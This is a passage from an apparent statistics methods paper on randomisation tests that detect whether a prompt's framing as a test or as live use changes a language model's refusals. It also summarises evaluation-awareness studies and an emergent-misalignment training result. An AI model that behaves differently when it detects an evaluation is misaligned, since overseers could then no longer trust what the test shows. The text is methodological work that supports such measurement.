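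With the adjusted statistics, only three or five of the 720 orders match the real result, so the randomisation test also finds that stays lengthened. The quasi-randomisation tests gave the right direction but mostly overstated the strength of the evidence. An evaluator can likewise use a statistic that corrects for the time of each run. It may detect more, and the randomisation test is still exact even if the correction is wrong.

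### Changes in the served model and the order of runs

Suppose an evaluator sends every request with the live label first, then sends them all again with the test label. The label has no effect, but the provider updates the model between the two phases, and the refusal rate rises from 20% to 50%. For each request, the model refuses only in the later run with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and only in the earlier run with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. On average, the refusal therefore falls under the test label in four of five discordant pairs, as it might if the label caused refusals. A one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level rejects the null about 26% of the time with twelve requests, and about 99% of the time with a hundred. A larger sample makes this false rejection more likely because the refusal rate differs between the phases.

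If the evaluator instead flips a coin for each request to decide which label to use in the earlier phase, a refusal in the later phase is equally likely to have either label. The false-positive rate is then at most 5%, no matter how large the update is.

This kind of change affected a real experiment. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, compared two ways of asking a model to edit a program. One was a plain list of changes. The other attached each comment to a line number and quoted the line. Lamberti called Anthropic's Sonnet model by an alias, a general name that the service translates into a specific version. For 142 early runs, the alias led to claude-sonnet-4-6 and not to claude-sonnet-5, which served the rest. Lamberti found the problem by checking the version recorded in every response, and reran the affected calls.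 The two versions wrote answers of very different average length in one part of the study:

| Version | Plain list | Quoted lines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 398 tokens | 366 tokens | −8% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 864 tokens | 494 tokens | −43% |

If the older version had answered all the prompts with plain lists and the newer version all those with quoted lines, quoting would have appeared to lengthen answers by 24%. If the versions had been swapped, quoting would have appeared to shorten answers by 58%. Random assignment would have prevented both errors, although the estimated effect would still have been a mixture of the two versions' effects, −8% and −43%.

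When one framing's runs are already months old, the evaluator can no longer randomise and can only look for signs of drift. Lamberti ran several new formats on two Claude models in October and compared them with runs from July. To check for drift, Lamberti first repeated 72 of the July calls. The median answer length fell by 2.5% to 12.0%, depending on the model and format, which was within the limits set in advance. However, in one of the four cases the check could have missed a change of up to about 30%, so Lamberti classed these comparisons as exploratory. Drift of that size could not explain why Claude Opus wrote 374% more tokens when the comments quoted the wrong lines, but it could more plausibly explain the 10% reduction that followed a change of wording.

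The order in which the framings run can matter even if the model stays the same. Many providers store recently processed text so that they can reuse it more cheaply. At the prices Lamberti used, storing text costs twice the normal input price, and reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price. If two framings share a long opening, that opening can cost twenty times as much for the framing that runs first as for the one that runs second. An evaluator who compares costs and always uses the same order would mistake this difference for an effect of the framing.

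Alternating the framings (live, test, live, test) reduces the effect of slow drift, but the test framing still has the advantage of coming second in every pair. Choosing the order within each pair by coin flip keeps both drift and position from systematically favouring one framing.

### When one run influences another

Flipping a coin for each pair protects against differences between slots, but not against one run influencing another. Suppose an evaluator sends both copies of each request in the same conversation and flips a coin to decide which copy goes first. The model always answers the first copy, but it refuses the second if the first carried the test label, because that label is still in the conversation.

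| Coin | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Test label first | Test: answered | Live: refused |
| Live label first | Live: answered | Test: answered |

Every refusal occurs under the live label, although the test label causes all of them. With twelve requests, the coin puts the test label first in six on average. Six discordant pairs that all point the same way have a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. There is a 61% chance of at least six such pairs, which would lead the evaluator to reject the null and wrongly conclude that the live label causes refusals.

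The data cannot reveal the mistake, because the two labels in a pair are always opposite. The second copy is labelled live exactly when the first is labelled test. Flipping a separate coin for each copy would give some pairs two test labels and others two live labels, and those pairs would show which copy's label mattered. Sending every request in a new conversation is simpler.

Rejecting the null is correct here, because the null rules out any influence between slots. But the rejection does not show that a run's own label affects that run.

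Some influence between runs does not affect the test's validity. For example, a cache might return the stored answer to a repeated request, regardless of the framing. The second response then depends entirely on the first. But if the label has no effect on the first response, both responses have the same distribution however the coin lands, so the distributional null is true and the test is still exact. However, because the two responses always agree, the test could never detect an effect of the label, and a large p-value would not be evidence that there is none.

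### SPECFORM

Panossian's SPECFORM experiment shows what a fully randomised comparison of two prompt formats involves. A verbal theory leaves open some of the choices needed to write a program from it, so two models may write quite different programs from the same words. Panossian asked whether labelled instructions would make their programs more alike than connected prose would.

The prompts used five accounts based on psychological theories, such as a theory of how people work out where a memory came from. Each account had five propositions. The prose format wrote each proposition as one sentence, "With [hold], if we [change], then [response]". The instruction format put the same three pieces of text on separate lines labelled HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. The two models, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, replied with eleven equations that made up a small program.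 Ordinary software then varied the program's inputs and recorded how its outputs changed, so no language model judged the results.

The 320 calls formed sixteen blocks of two slots. Each slot had ten calls, one for each combination of the two models and five accounts. A random bit for each block determined which of its slots used instructions.

Panossian fixed the analysis plan and had it timestamped before the random bits existed. The bits came from combining a digital fingerprint of the plan with a number that NIST was due to publish two hours after a chosen starting point. The rules allowed no second draw. An experimenter who picks a seed privately could try several and keep the assignment that looks most favourable. The p-value would then be wrong because the assignment mechanism used in the calculation would not be the real one. A public draw lets readers check that this did not happen.

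#### Why there are 65,536 assignments

The null hypothesis was that every one of the 32 slots would have given the same responses under either format:

Yᵦₛ(instructions) = Yᵦₛ(prose) for every block b and slot s.

The models ran at temperature one, so their output was random, but the test is also exact under the distributional null.

The first of the two main measures used the distance between the two models' programs for the same account, averaged over the five accounts. If d(prose) and d(instructions) are a block's distances under each format, its score is

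M = 2 × (d(prose) − d(instructions)) / (d(prose) + d(instructions)).

A positive M means the programs were more alike under instructions. Suppose the distances are 0.06 under prose and 0.04 under instructions. M is 2 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.4. If the format made no difference and the block's bit had come out the other way, the same programs would have carried opposite labels, and M would have been −0.4. Each block would therefore contribute either its observed score or the negative. Sixteen blocks give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of signs, few enough for a computer to list them all.

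The sample size for the test is sixteen, not 320, because all ten calls in a slot share one random bit. M also cannot be computed from a single call, because it compares programs from both models under both formats. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015, which requires all sixteen scores to be positive.

If all the scores were the same size, twelve positive blocks would give a p-value of 0.038 and eleven would give 0.105. Eleven can give a p-value below 0.05 when the negative scores are close to zero, because those scores hardly reduce the average. One of SPECFORM's own results had eleven positive blocks and a p-value of 0.028. Panossian's statement that no set of magnitudes can reach 0.05 with only eleven positive blocks is therefore true only for scores of similar size.

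#### Results

Panossian registered two hypotheses about how the programs responded when the software changed one input, and when it changed two inputs together. The second main measure, G, was the share of comparisons in which a program was closer to the other model's program for the same account than to a program for a different account. Panossian calculated both measures twice, once from the raw responses and once from ranks of their sizes.

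| Inputs changed | Scoring | Average M | p-value | Change in G under instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Raw | 0.031 | 0.399 | −0.048 | 0.946 |
| One | Ranks | −0.038 | 0.847 | −0.036 | 0.916 |
| Two | Raw | 0.517 | 0.0013 | 0.011 | 0.303 |
| Two | Ranks | 0.069 | 0.028 | −0.006 | 0.672 |

To support both hypotheses, the results had to meet 27 criteria under each kind of scoring, for a total of 108 checks. They passed 19. G stayed between 0.469 and 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected by chance and far below the required 0.80.

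The exception is the average M of 0.517 when two inputs changed. Only 82 of the 65,536 assignments give a value at least as large, so the p-value is 0.0013. This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, which is 5% divided by the twenty tests. Removing the most extreme block raises the p-value only to 0.0025. When the test uses ranks, the effect is much smaller, and removing that block raises the p-value from 0.028 to 0.057.

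All twenty tests are valid under the sharp null that the format changed no program, so one rejection that survives the correction is enough to reject it. If SPECFORM's assumptions hold, the format probably did change some programs. But the results do not support Panossian's broader prediction that instructions make the two models' programs reliably more alike.

The other large p-values are weak evidence that the format has no effect. For each of the eleven outputs, between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses were exactly zero, so most input changes had no effect on most outputs. Panossian also had no positive control, a comparison with a known difference that the experiment should detect, so it is unclear how large an effect SPECFORM could have missed.

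#### SPECFORM's two assumptions

The first assumption is that slots do not influence each other. Separate calls prevent influence through a shared conversation, but Panossian sent all 320 within 492 seconds, with eight in progress at a time, and the provider may have processed some of them in the same batch. Batching can change a model's output, so the format of one prompt could in principle have affected the response to another, though the effect would probably be small.

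Drift is a smaller concern, since the largest correlation between a call's place in the sequence and any measured quantity was 0.057. Even a strong trend would not have biased the comparison, because a slot's place in the schedule did not depend on its format.

The second assumption, that each format is a single treatment, is safer because neither template varied between blocks. But the two templates differ in labels, capital letters, bullets and layout, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. It also provides no evidence about other ways of writing instructions.

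### Three papers that swap labels without randomising them

Three recent papers calculate p-values by the same method as SPECFORM, but without random assignment: Lamberti's, *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

| Paper | Comparison | What the test swaps | Random assignment | What the p-value rests on |
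|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamberti | Plain list or quoted lines | The sign of each task's average difference | None reported | Independent tasks with symmetric differences, and a stable service |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | Correct English or learners' errors | The two conditions of each test item | None reported | Independent items with symmetric differences |
| Nadaf | Insecure code, or the same code framed as educational, as training data | The sign of each prompt group's difference | None | Independent prompt groups with symmetric differences, for one pair of training updates |

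#### Code edits

Lamberti gave seven models 36 tasks, with thirteen runs per task under each format. The test averages the runs within each task and flips the signs of the 36 differences 100,000 times. Lamberti states the assumption that, if there is no average effect, the differences are symmetric around zero in a population of similar tasks.

Averaging first mattered because repeated runs of the same task were very similar. Lamberti estimates that 468 pairs of runs on Sonnet carried about as much information on answer length as 45 independent pairs. The tasks also resembled each other, with only 26 distinct comments among the 129, and Lamberti warns that this could make the p-values too small.

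Drift is unlikely to explain the results for the five models that ran on Lamberti's own computer. Their weights did not change, and when Lamberti repeated ten archived runs with the same settings, all ten responses were identical to the originals. The quoted lines raised the share of correct edits by 9 to 31 percentage points in four of these models. For the two hosted models, the p-values are also valid only if the service treated both formats alike. Lamberti could have ensured this with almost no extra work by flipping a coin before each pair of calls.

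Random assignment would not have caught another fault that Lamberti found. The software on the local computer cut long prompts to 4,096 tokens by dropping most of the text before the end. This removed the instructions and most of the program but kept the quoted lines, which came last, so the fault affected the two formats differently. A randomised test would have given a valid p-value for the effect of the format on these truncated prompts, which was not the effect of interest. After Lamberti fixed the fault, the number of local models with a significant gain in correctness rose from one to four.

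#### Learners' errors

Marcuzzi and colleagues inserted mistakes typical of people learning English into questions that test for social bias. With errors in about 30% of the words, one Llama model's gender-bias score on a pronoun test rose from 29.2 to 34.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. They ran each item both with and without errors. The randomisation test swaps each item's two conditions with probability one half, and repeats this 10,000 times.

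A program chose at random where to put the errors, but this is not random assignment of the conditions. Fixing the sampler's seed isn't either, since it only makes the results reproducible. Still, drift is unlikely because the researchers ran models with fixed weights on their own computers. If the errors did not change the probability of each answer, and the runs were independent, the sampler's randomness would make the two sets of answers to an item exchangeable even without random assignment. The p-value is therefore reasonable evidence against the distributional null.

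Marcuzzi and colleagues make the stronger claim that errors increase bias on average. Testing that claim by swapping conditions also requires the effects to be symmetric across a population of items. Random assignment would not remove this requirement, because symmetry depends on how effects vary between items, not on how the runs were scheduled.

#### Training data

Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as educational, so the framing was in the training data rather than in a prompt. Nadaf calculated the first step of training on each dataset and measured how far that step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. The shift was larger for the plain insecure code in 69% of the groups. None of 10,000 random assignments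 of signs to the group differences gave an average as large as the real one, so the p-value was 1/10,001.

Nadaf's 75 differences all come from the same two training steps. Nadaf says that the sign of each difference is arbitrary under the null, but all 75 signs would reverse together if the two datasets exchanged labels. A randomisation test that assigned the framing to datasets would have only two arrangements here, and its one-sided p-value could not be below 1/2.

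Nadaf's p-value therefore supports a claim about other prompts, with these two training steps held fixed, but not about other datasets. Nadaf similarly notes elsewhere that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with new prompts but not with a new training run. The models' actual answers did not follow the same pattern. After training, the models given insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those given the educational version.

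## Whether the null concerns one wording or a kind of framing

A randomisation test on two fixed texts gives a result about those two texts only. If one prompt opens with "This request is part of a safety evaluation" and the other with "A user sent this request in a live chat", a small p-value is evidence that swapping these openings changes how the model responds. That is enough for an evaluator who audits a benchmark with a fixed opening. But evaluators often conclude more broadly that the model behaves differently whenever a prompt announces a test, even though they tested only one of many possible announcements.

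*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in Indian languages, tests the narrow null that, for one model, one language and one set of prompts, the probability of refusal is the same under two cues. It uses McNemar's test to compare pairs of cues and Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's, to compare all five cues together. Both tests cover only the cues used in the study.

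### Versions of a framing

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when one name covers several treatments. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains Rubin's assumption that each individual has only one potential outcome under each exposure. If an exposure has several unrecognised versions, an individual may have several potential outcomes under it, in which case its effect has no single value.

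For a language model, each wording of a framing is a version. Slot i has a potential outcome Yᵢ(w) for every wording w, and the notation Yᵢ(test) is well defined only if

Yᵢ(w) = Yᵢ(w′) for all wordings w and w′ of the test framing.

Epidemiologists call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. It often fails for prompts. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models chose a target answer when the prompt was assertive. The effect was 42.5 percentage points in one family of wordings, 28.5 in a second and 20.1 in a third. Counting the choice of family as a source of uncertainty gave an interval from 20.7 to 42.0 points, much wider than the interval without it.

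Related wordings can have opposite effects. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, calling a harmful request hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 points, while calling it graded lowered compliance by 5 or 6. Both words suggest that the prompt is not ordinary use, so an evaluator who tried only one could conclude that such framings raise compliance or that they lower it, depending on the word chosen.

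Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found the same problem in measurements of models' internal activations. Researchers compare activations under test and live prompts to score how well a model distinguishes the two. Noël paired each of six test wordings with each of six live wordings and kept the tasks identical. For one test wording, changing the live wording moved the correlation between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94 across four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. A conclusion about "evaluation awareness" can therefore depend heavily on the wording a researcher happens to choose, although this evidence comes from activations rather than behaviour.

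### Why the null for raw text is almost always false

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer, the standard kind of language model, different internal states at the last token.

1. The state is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The states for two prompts therefore coincide either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting.
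2. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, which rules out the first possibility.
3. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent almost surely does not move them into a set of measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same.

The argument extends from internal states to responses, which are what an evaluator sees. The probability of each possible next token is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and some choice of weights gives the two prompts different probabilities, so the probabilities almost surely differ. Rounding, or a sampler that discards unlikely tokens, can still make them equal, but an evaluator has no reason to expect this at every token of a response.

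The distributional null for the full text is therefore almost always false, as is any sharp null meant to hold for every run the model could produce. With enough runs, a sensitive test will reject the distributional null for almost any two texts.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 runs of each query, the model answered yes 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second. One description of the experiment also ends the second query differently, with "a great man", so the full stops may not account for the whole gap. Fisher's exact test needs about 230 runs per query to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time.

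The three common replies are to test a feature of the response, to report the size of the effect, and to compare the effect with that of harmless changes.

A feature such as refusal does not escape the argument entirely, because its probability will also differ slightly between prompts. But a slight difference has little effect on an experiment of ordinary size. Suppose the test label raises the probability of refusal by δ on every request, and n independent runs carry that label. Imagine that each slot uses the same random number under either label, so that the label changes its outcome with probability δ. The data are then the same as if the label had no effect, unless it changed at least one of the n outcomes, which has probability at most nδ. A test at level α therefore rejects with probability at most

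α + nδ.

With twelve requests and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.05 + 0.012 = 0.062. The bound is not useful when the outcome is the full text, because even a trivial change to a prompt can change the text in most runs.

A large sample can make even a trivial difference detectable, so readers need the size of the effect to judge whether it matters. *Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues) compared positive and negative emotional framings over 28,000 trials on five models. Accuracy differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.42. The p-value of 0.91 could also have come from a small, uninformative experiment, but the interval rules out a difference of more than about half a percentage point for the framings tested.

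### Comparing a framing with harmless paraphrases

The third reply changes the null hypothesis. Acharyya and colleagues replace "these two texts have the same effect" with "the new text has the same effect as some harmless rewording of the old one". They estimate the rate of yes answers, p̂ⱼ, for each of m harmless wordings, and the rate p̂′ for the new text. The statistic is

T = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|,

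the distance from the new text to the nearest harmless wording. The test rejects when T exceeds a threshold. In their example, the harmless wordings varied Fisher's title, the form of his name and his description as a statistician or biostatistician. The test mostly stopped rejecting the change from "RA" to "R.A.", but could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

This test is valid only as the numbers of wordings and runs grow. It also assumes that the rates are spread evenly over an interval, but in the example they were not. The smallest budget that kept the theoretical bound on false rejections below 10% was two million calls.

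In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding comparison. They studied experiments in which researchers change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that fact. Their first experiment used 919 medical questions in which gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped the gendered words in each question, and separately had a model paraphrase one sentence.

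| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Without the paraphrases, the smaller model would have appeared highly sensitive to gender. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but in that model the swap did have a slightly larger effect than the paraphrase.

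The paraphrase must change about as many tokens as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit by the share of tokens altered, usually to within half a percentage point.

For prompt i, let pᵢ be the original, pᵢ′ the targeted edit and pᵢ″ the paraphrase. Their main test uses

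Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

where d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. The three versions of a prompt share its content, so their answers are correlated, and taking the difference within each prompt allows for this. A one-sided paired t-test then treats the differences from separate prompts as independent. For measures that summarise the whole dataset, such as the share of changed answers, they resample prompts instead. Neither method is exact.

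Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three triage questions, five measures and two Llama models, with 100 patient descriptions. Only five were significant after correction, all for the smaller model and the edit that added colourful language. In a separate check, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than resampling the same prompt did. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, so resampling the same prompt is not a substitute for paraphrasing it.

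The method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But with only 100 descriptions, a non-significant result is weak evidence against a modest effect. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can alter the meaning of a medical description, which makes the baseline too large and the test too conservative.

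A more basic limitation is that d ignores direction. Suppose a test label raises every request's refusal probability by three points, while paraphrases move it by five points up or down at random. The label has the smaller effect on each request, but only the label changes the average refusal rate. Yang and colleagues handle this case with a regression that estimates direction. Across 4,472 short biographies, changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered a Qwen model's log-odds of answering "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5. Yet the swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

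An evaluator could also rank a framing against several harmless paraphrases by how much each changes the model's behaviour. If the framing is exchangeable with k such paraphrases, it produces the largest change with probability 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least nineteen paraphrases, however many requests the evaluator sends.

### When every request shares the same wordings

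In the medical experiments, each prompt had its own paraphrase, so the quirks of a paraphrase affected only that prompt. A framing clause is usually the same for every request. If its wording happens to encourage refusals, adding requests does not average that effect out.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies this problem in simulated market research. A model plays N shoppers, each with an age, occupation and income. Each shopper sees M wordings of message A and M of message B, R times each, and each time answers yes or no to buying the product. The usual analysis computes one average difference per shopper and applies a paired test, such as the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to the N differences.

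Helm and Priebe measured false rejections by splitting fifty ways of asking to buy sneakers into two groups and comparing them. Both groups describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a preference at most 5% of the time. In some designs, the standard tests found a preference more than 80% of the time. With fifty shoppers, the sign test's false rejection rate was between 31% and 72% for all of the ten models except one, which always answered yes.

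The two groups of sentences probably did have different average effects on the shoppers. If so, rejecting the null was correct for those particular sentences, but misleading as evidence about products.

A short calculation shows why more shoppers make this worse. Let s² be the variance of the part of the difference that all shoppers share because they read the same sentences, and v the variance of the part specific to each shopper. The average over N shoppers has variance s² + v/N. A paired t-test estimates the variance from differences between shoppers, which do not reveal the shared part, so it uses v/N. The true variance is larger by a factor of

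1 + N s²/v.

If s² is a tenth of v, the factor is 6 with fifty shoppers, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 42% of the time. With five hundred shoppers, the factor is 51 and the test rejects about 78% of the time. The same calculation applies to an evaluator who sends many requests under one wording of each framing, with requests in place of shoppers.

Helm and Priebe model the dependence on the logit scale, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For shopper i and wording j of message A, the probability of a yes satisfies

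logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the shopper's baseline, uⱼ is a shift common to all shoppers and εᵢⱼ is specific to one shopper and wording. Message B adds a constant β₁, which is zero under the null. ρ is the share of the variation due to wording that is common to all shoppers, and their estimates of it range from 0.09 to 0.48. As printed, the model gives both messages the same uⱼ and εᵢⱼ. These terms cancel under the null, so the sign test would not reject too often. It rejects too often when each message has its own shifts, as in the sneaker experiment, where the sentences in the two groups differed.

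Their proposed test first averages over shoppers, which leaves one difference, dⱼ, for each of the M pairs of wordings. It then flips the signs of these differences at random. With fifty shoppers, the test rejected the sneaker null between 2% and 8% of the time for the same nine models.

The number of wordings now limits the p-value. Five pairs have 32 sign patterns, so the exact two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test cannot reject at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe report that the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots up to 67% of the time with five wordings, but the exact calculation cannot produce that result. For the same reason, their theorem that power approaches 1 as repetitions increase, for any fixed number of wordings, fails at the 5% level with five or fewer wordings. Their advice to use calls for more wordings rather than more repetitions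 is still sound.

### Treating the text as the unit

The test wordings are not paired with the live wordings, so an evaluator can shuffle the labels across all the texts instead of swapping them within arbitrary pairs.

1. Write k wordings of the test framing and k of the live framing, and send every request with all 2k texts.
2. Average the outcome for each text over all requests and runs, which leaves 2k numbers.
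3. Subtract the mean of the live texts from the mean of the test texts.
4. Repeat the subtraction for every way of calling k of the texts "test", and count the results at least as large as the real one.

Four wordings of each framing give 70 possible labellings, the same number as for the eight cups in Fisher's tea tasting. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows.

| Framing | Refusal rate for each wording | Mean |
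|---|---|---|
| Test | 62%, 55%, 51%, 44% | 53% |
| Live | 48%, 43%, 40%, 37% | 42% |

Only one other labelling, which swaps the 44% and 48% texts, gives a larger difference. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. With a thousand requests and the same rates, a test that relabels individual runs would give a p-value below one in a billion. That result would be correct for these eight texts but would provide little evidence about other wordings.

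Even if every test wording produced more refusals than every live wording, the one-sided p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible with eight wordings split evenly. A million more requests would make the eight rates more precise but would not lower this limit. Similarly, Noël found that unlimited test items would raise the reliability with which probe scores rank models to only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël also warns against treating the 36 pairs from a six-by-six design as 36 separate draws, since each wording appears in six of them. The text-level test would instead relabel the twelve wordings, which can be done in 924 ways.

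#### Why the wordings must be exchangeable

The 70 labellings are equally likely under the null only if the eight texts are exchangeable. This holds, for example, if each text is drawn independently from the population of wordings for its framing, and the test and live populations have the same distribution of refusal rates. The proof of exactness then works as before, conditional on the eight observed rates.

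Random assignment cannot guarantee this. An experimenter can randomise which text to show in each slot, but not what the text means. "This is a safety evaluation" refers to a test whichever slot it is assigned to. By contrast, Helm and Priebe could put any sneaker sentence in either group because the groups differed only in name.

Social scientists face the same restriction when studying how people respond to texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, but want to know the effects of hidden features that they cannot manipulate directly. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that other features, such as a biography's length, may be correlated with the feature of interest. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) therefore distinguish the effect of giving readers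 a document with a feature from the effect of the feature with everything else held fixed. If all the test wordings are long and formal and all the live ones are short and casual, the text-level test may detect length or tone.

The text-level test is therefore a quasi-randomisation test, which *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), following Hemerik and Goeman, calls a permutation test.

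Paraphrasing can easily break exchangeability. Suppose an evaluator writes one test clause and one live clause, then asks a model for three paraphrases of each. In the extreme case, all versions of a clause have the same effect, and the two original clauses differ slightly in effect for reasons unrelated to testing. The two sets of rates would then separate completely every time. The one-sided test would give a p-value of 1/70 whenever the test clause had the higher rate, so it would reject a true null half the time. Wordings written independently by different authors are safer.

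*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that psychology researchers can treat stimuli as random without sampling them randomly, because they could have chosen other stimuli and want their conclusions to cover those too. The same reasoning justifies counting wordings as a source of uncertainty, even though nobody draws them at random from a population, but it does not make a biased selection exchangeable.

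#### Templates with one phrase swapped

A template such as "The following message comes from a ___" lets the evaluator change one phrase and keep the rest. Because the template exists before anyone fills the gap, the evaluator can flip a coin for each slot to choose between "safety evaluation" and "live user". The resulting test is exact for the null that this swap changes no outcome.

To generalise to other templates, the evaluator has to swap the two versions of each template as a whole. This gives fewer labellings than separate wordings do.

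| Wordings or templates per framing | Labellings, separate wordings | Smallest one-sided p | Labellings, matched templates | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 64 | 0.016 |

If the eight refusal rates above came from four templates, paired in order, the differences would be 14, 12, 11 and 7 points. All four are positive, but the p-value is still as high as 1/16. However, pairing cancels out anything the two versions of a template share, which helps when templates differ greatly. The first row also describes SPECFORM, which had one template per format.

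Swapping whole templates assumes that their effects are symmetric around zero in a wider population. It also leaves the phrases themselves fixed, so twenty templates containing "safety evaluation" and "live user" still compare only those two phrases, which differ in length and familiarity as well as meaning. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) similarly warns that editing texts by adjusting a model's internal features also tends to disturb features correlated with the target.

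Swaps that look harmless can change something important. To make the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems into templates and wrote fifty versions of each with new names and numbers. They found that models did worse on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran twenty of the models with an analysis that resampled templates instead of individual questions. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those eight.

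## When the framing has no effect on average but changes single responses

Suppose a test label makes a model refuse five requests it would otherwise answer, and answer five it would otherwise refuse. The weak (Neyman) null is then true, but the sharp (Fisher) null is false. A randomisation test calculates its p-value assuming the sharp null, so a small p-value is direct evidence only that the label changes at least one response.

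Most evaluators want to conclude that the label makes refusals more or less common overall. Cohen and Fogarty (2021), in *Gaussian Prepivoting for Finite Population Causal Inference*, warn that rejecting the sharp null does not generally justify claiming a direction for the average effect. Whether it does depends mainly on how the evaluator scores responses. If outcomes are yes-or-no and each label is equally likely to be assigned, the usual tests are also valid for the weak null. With graded scores, these tests can reject a true weak null far too often.

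### Ding's paradox

At a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in 1935, Neyman and Fisher argued over which null made sense. Since the sharp null implies the weak null, anyone who rejects the weak null should also reject the sharp one. Ding showed that the standard tests often reject the weak null without rejecting the sharp one. Neyman's test divides the difference in means by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Ding simulated two experiments in which the treatment affected individual units, so the sharp null was false. Each had 100 units and 1,000 random assignments, and Ding applied both Neyman's and Fisher's tests at the 5% level.

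| Units treated | Rejected both nulls | Rejected only the weak null | Rejected only the sharp null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 497 | 15 | 0 |
| 70 of 100 | 8 | 62 | 0 |

Fisher's and Neyman's tests estimate the variability of the difference differently. Fisher's test shuffles the labels, which mixes the two groups, and if their means differ, the mixture is more spread out than the groups themselves. With n pairs and yes-or-no outcomes, let m be the number of discordant pairs and d the difference in refusals. In large samples, Fisher's test uses d/√m and Neyman's uses d/√(m − d²/n), which is larger in magnitude whenever d is not zero.

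In the example with twelve requests, d is 6 and m is 8. Neyman's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.007, and the exact randomisation test gives 0.070. Neyman's test uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few pairs and can account for much of a gap like this. Ding cites an experiment with 86 pairs, of which 24 were discordant, split 16 to 8. Neyman's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.049. Fisher's randomisation test gives 0.076 when computed exactly and 0.051 with a normal approximation, so the approximation accounts for most of the gap.

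The paradox means that Fisher's test can miss effects that Neyman's test detects. This is not a logical contradiction, because failing to reject the sharp null does not show that it is true. Ding still recommends Fisher's test for small samples, where the large-sample comparison may not apply. A test that often indicates an average effect when there is none would be a more serious problem for an evaluator.

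### Three meanings of "no average effect"

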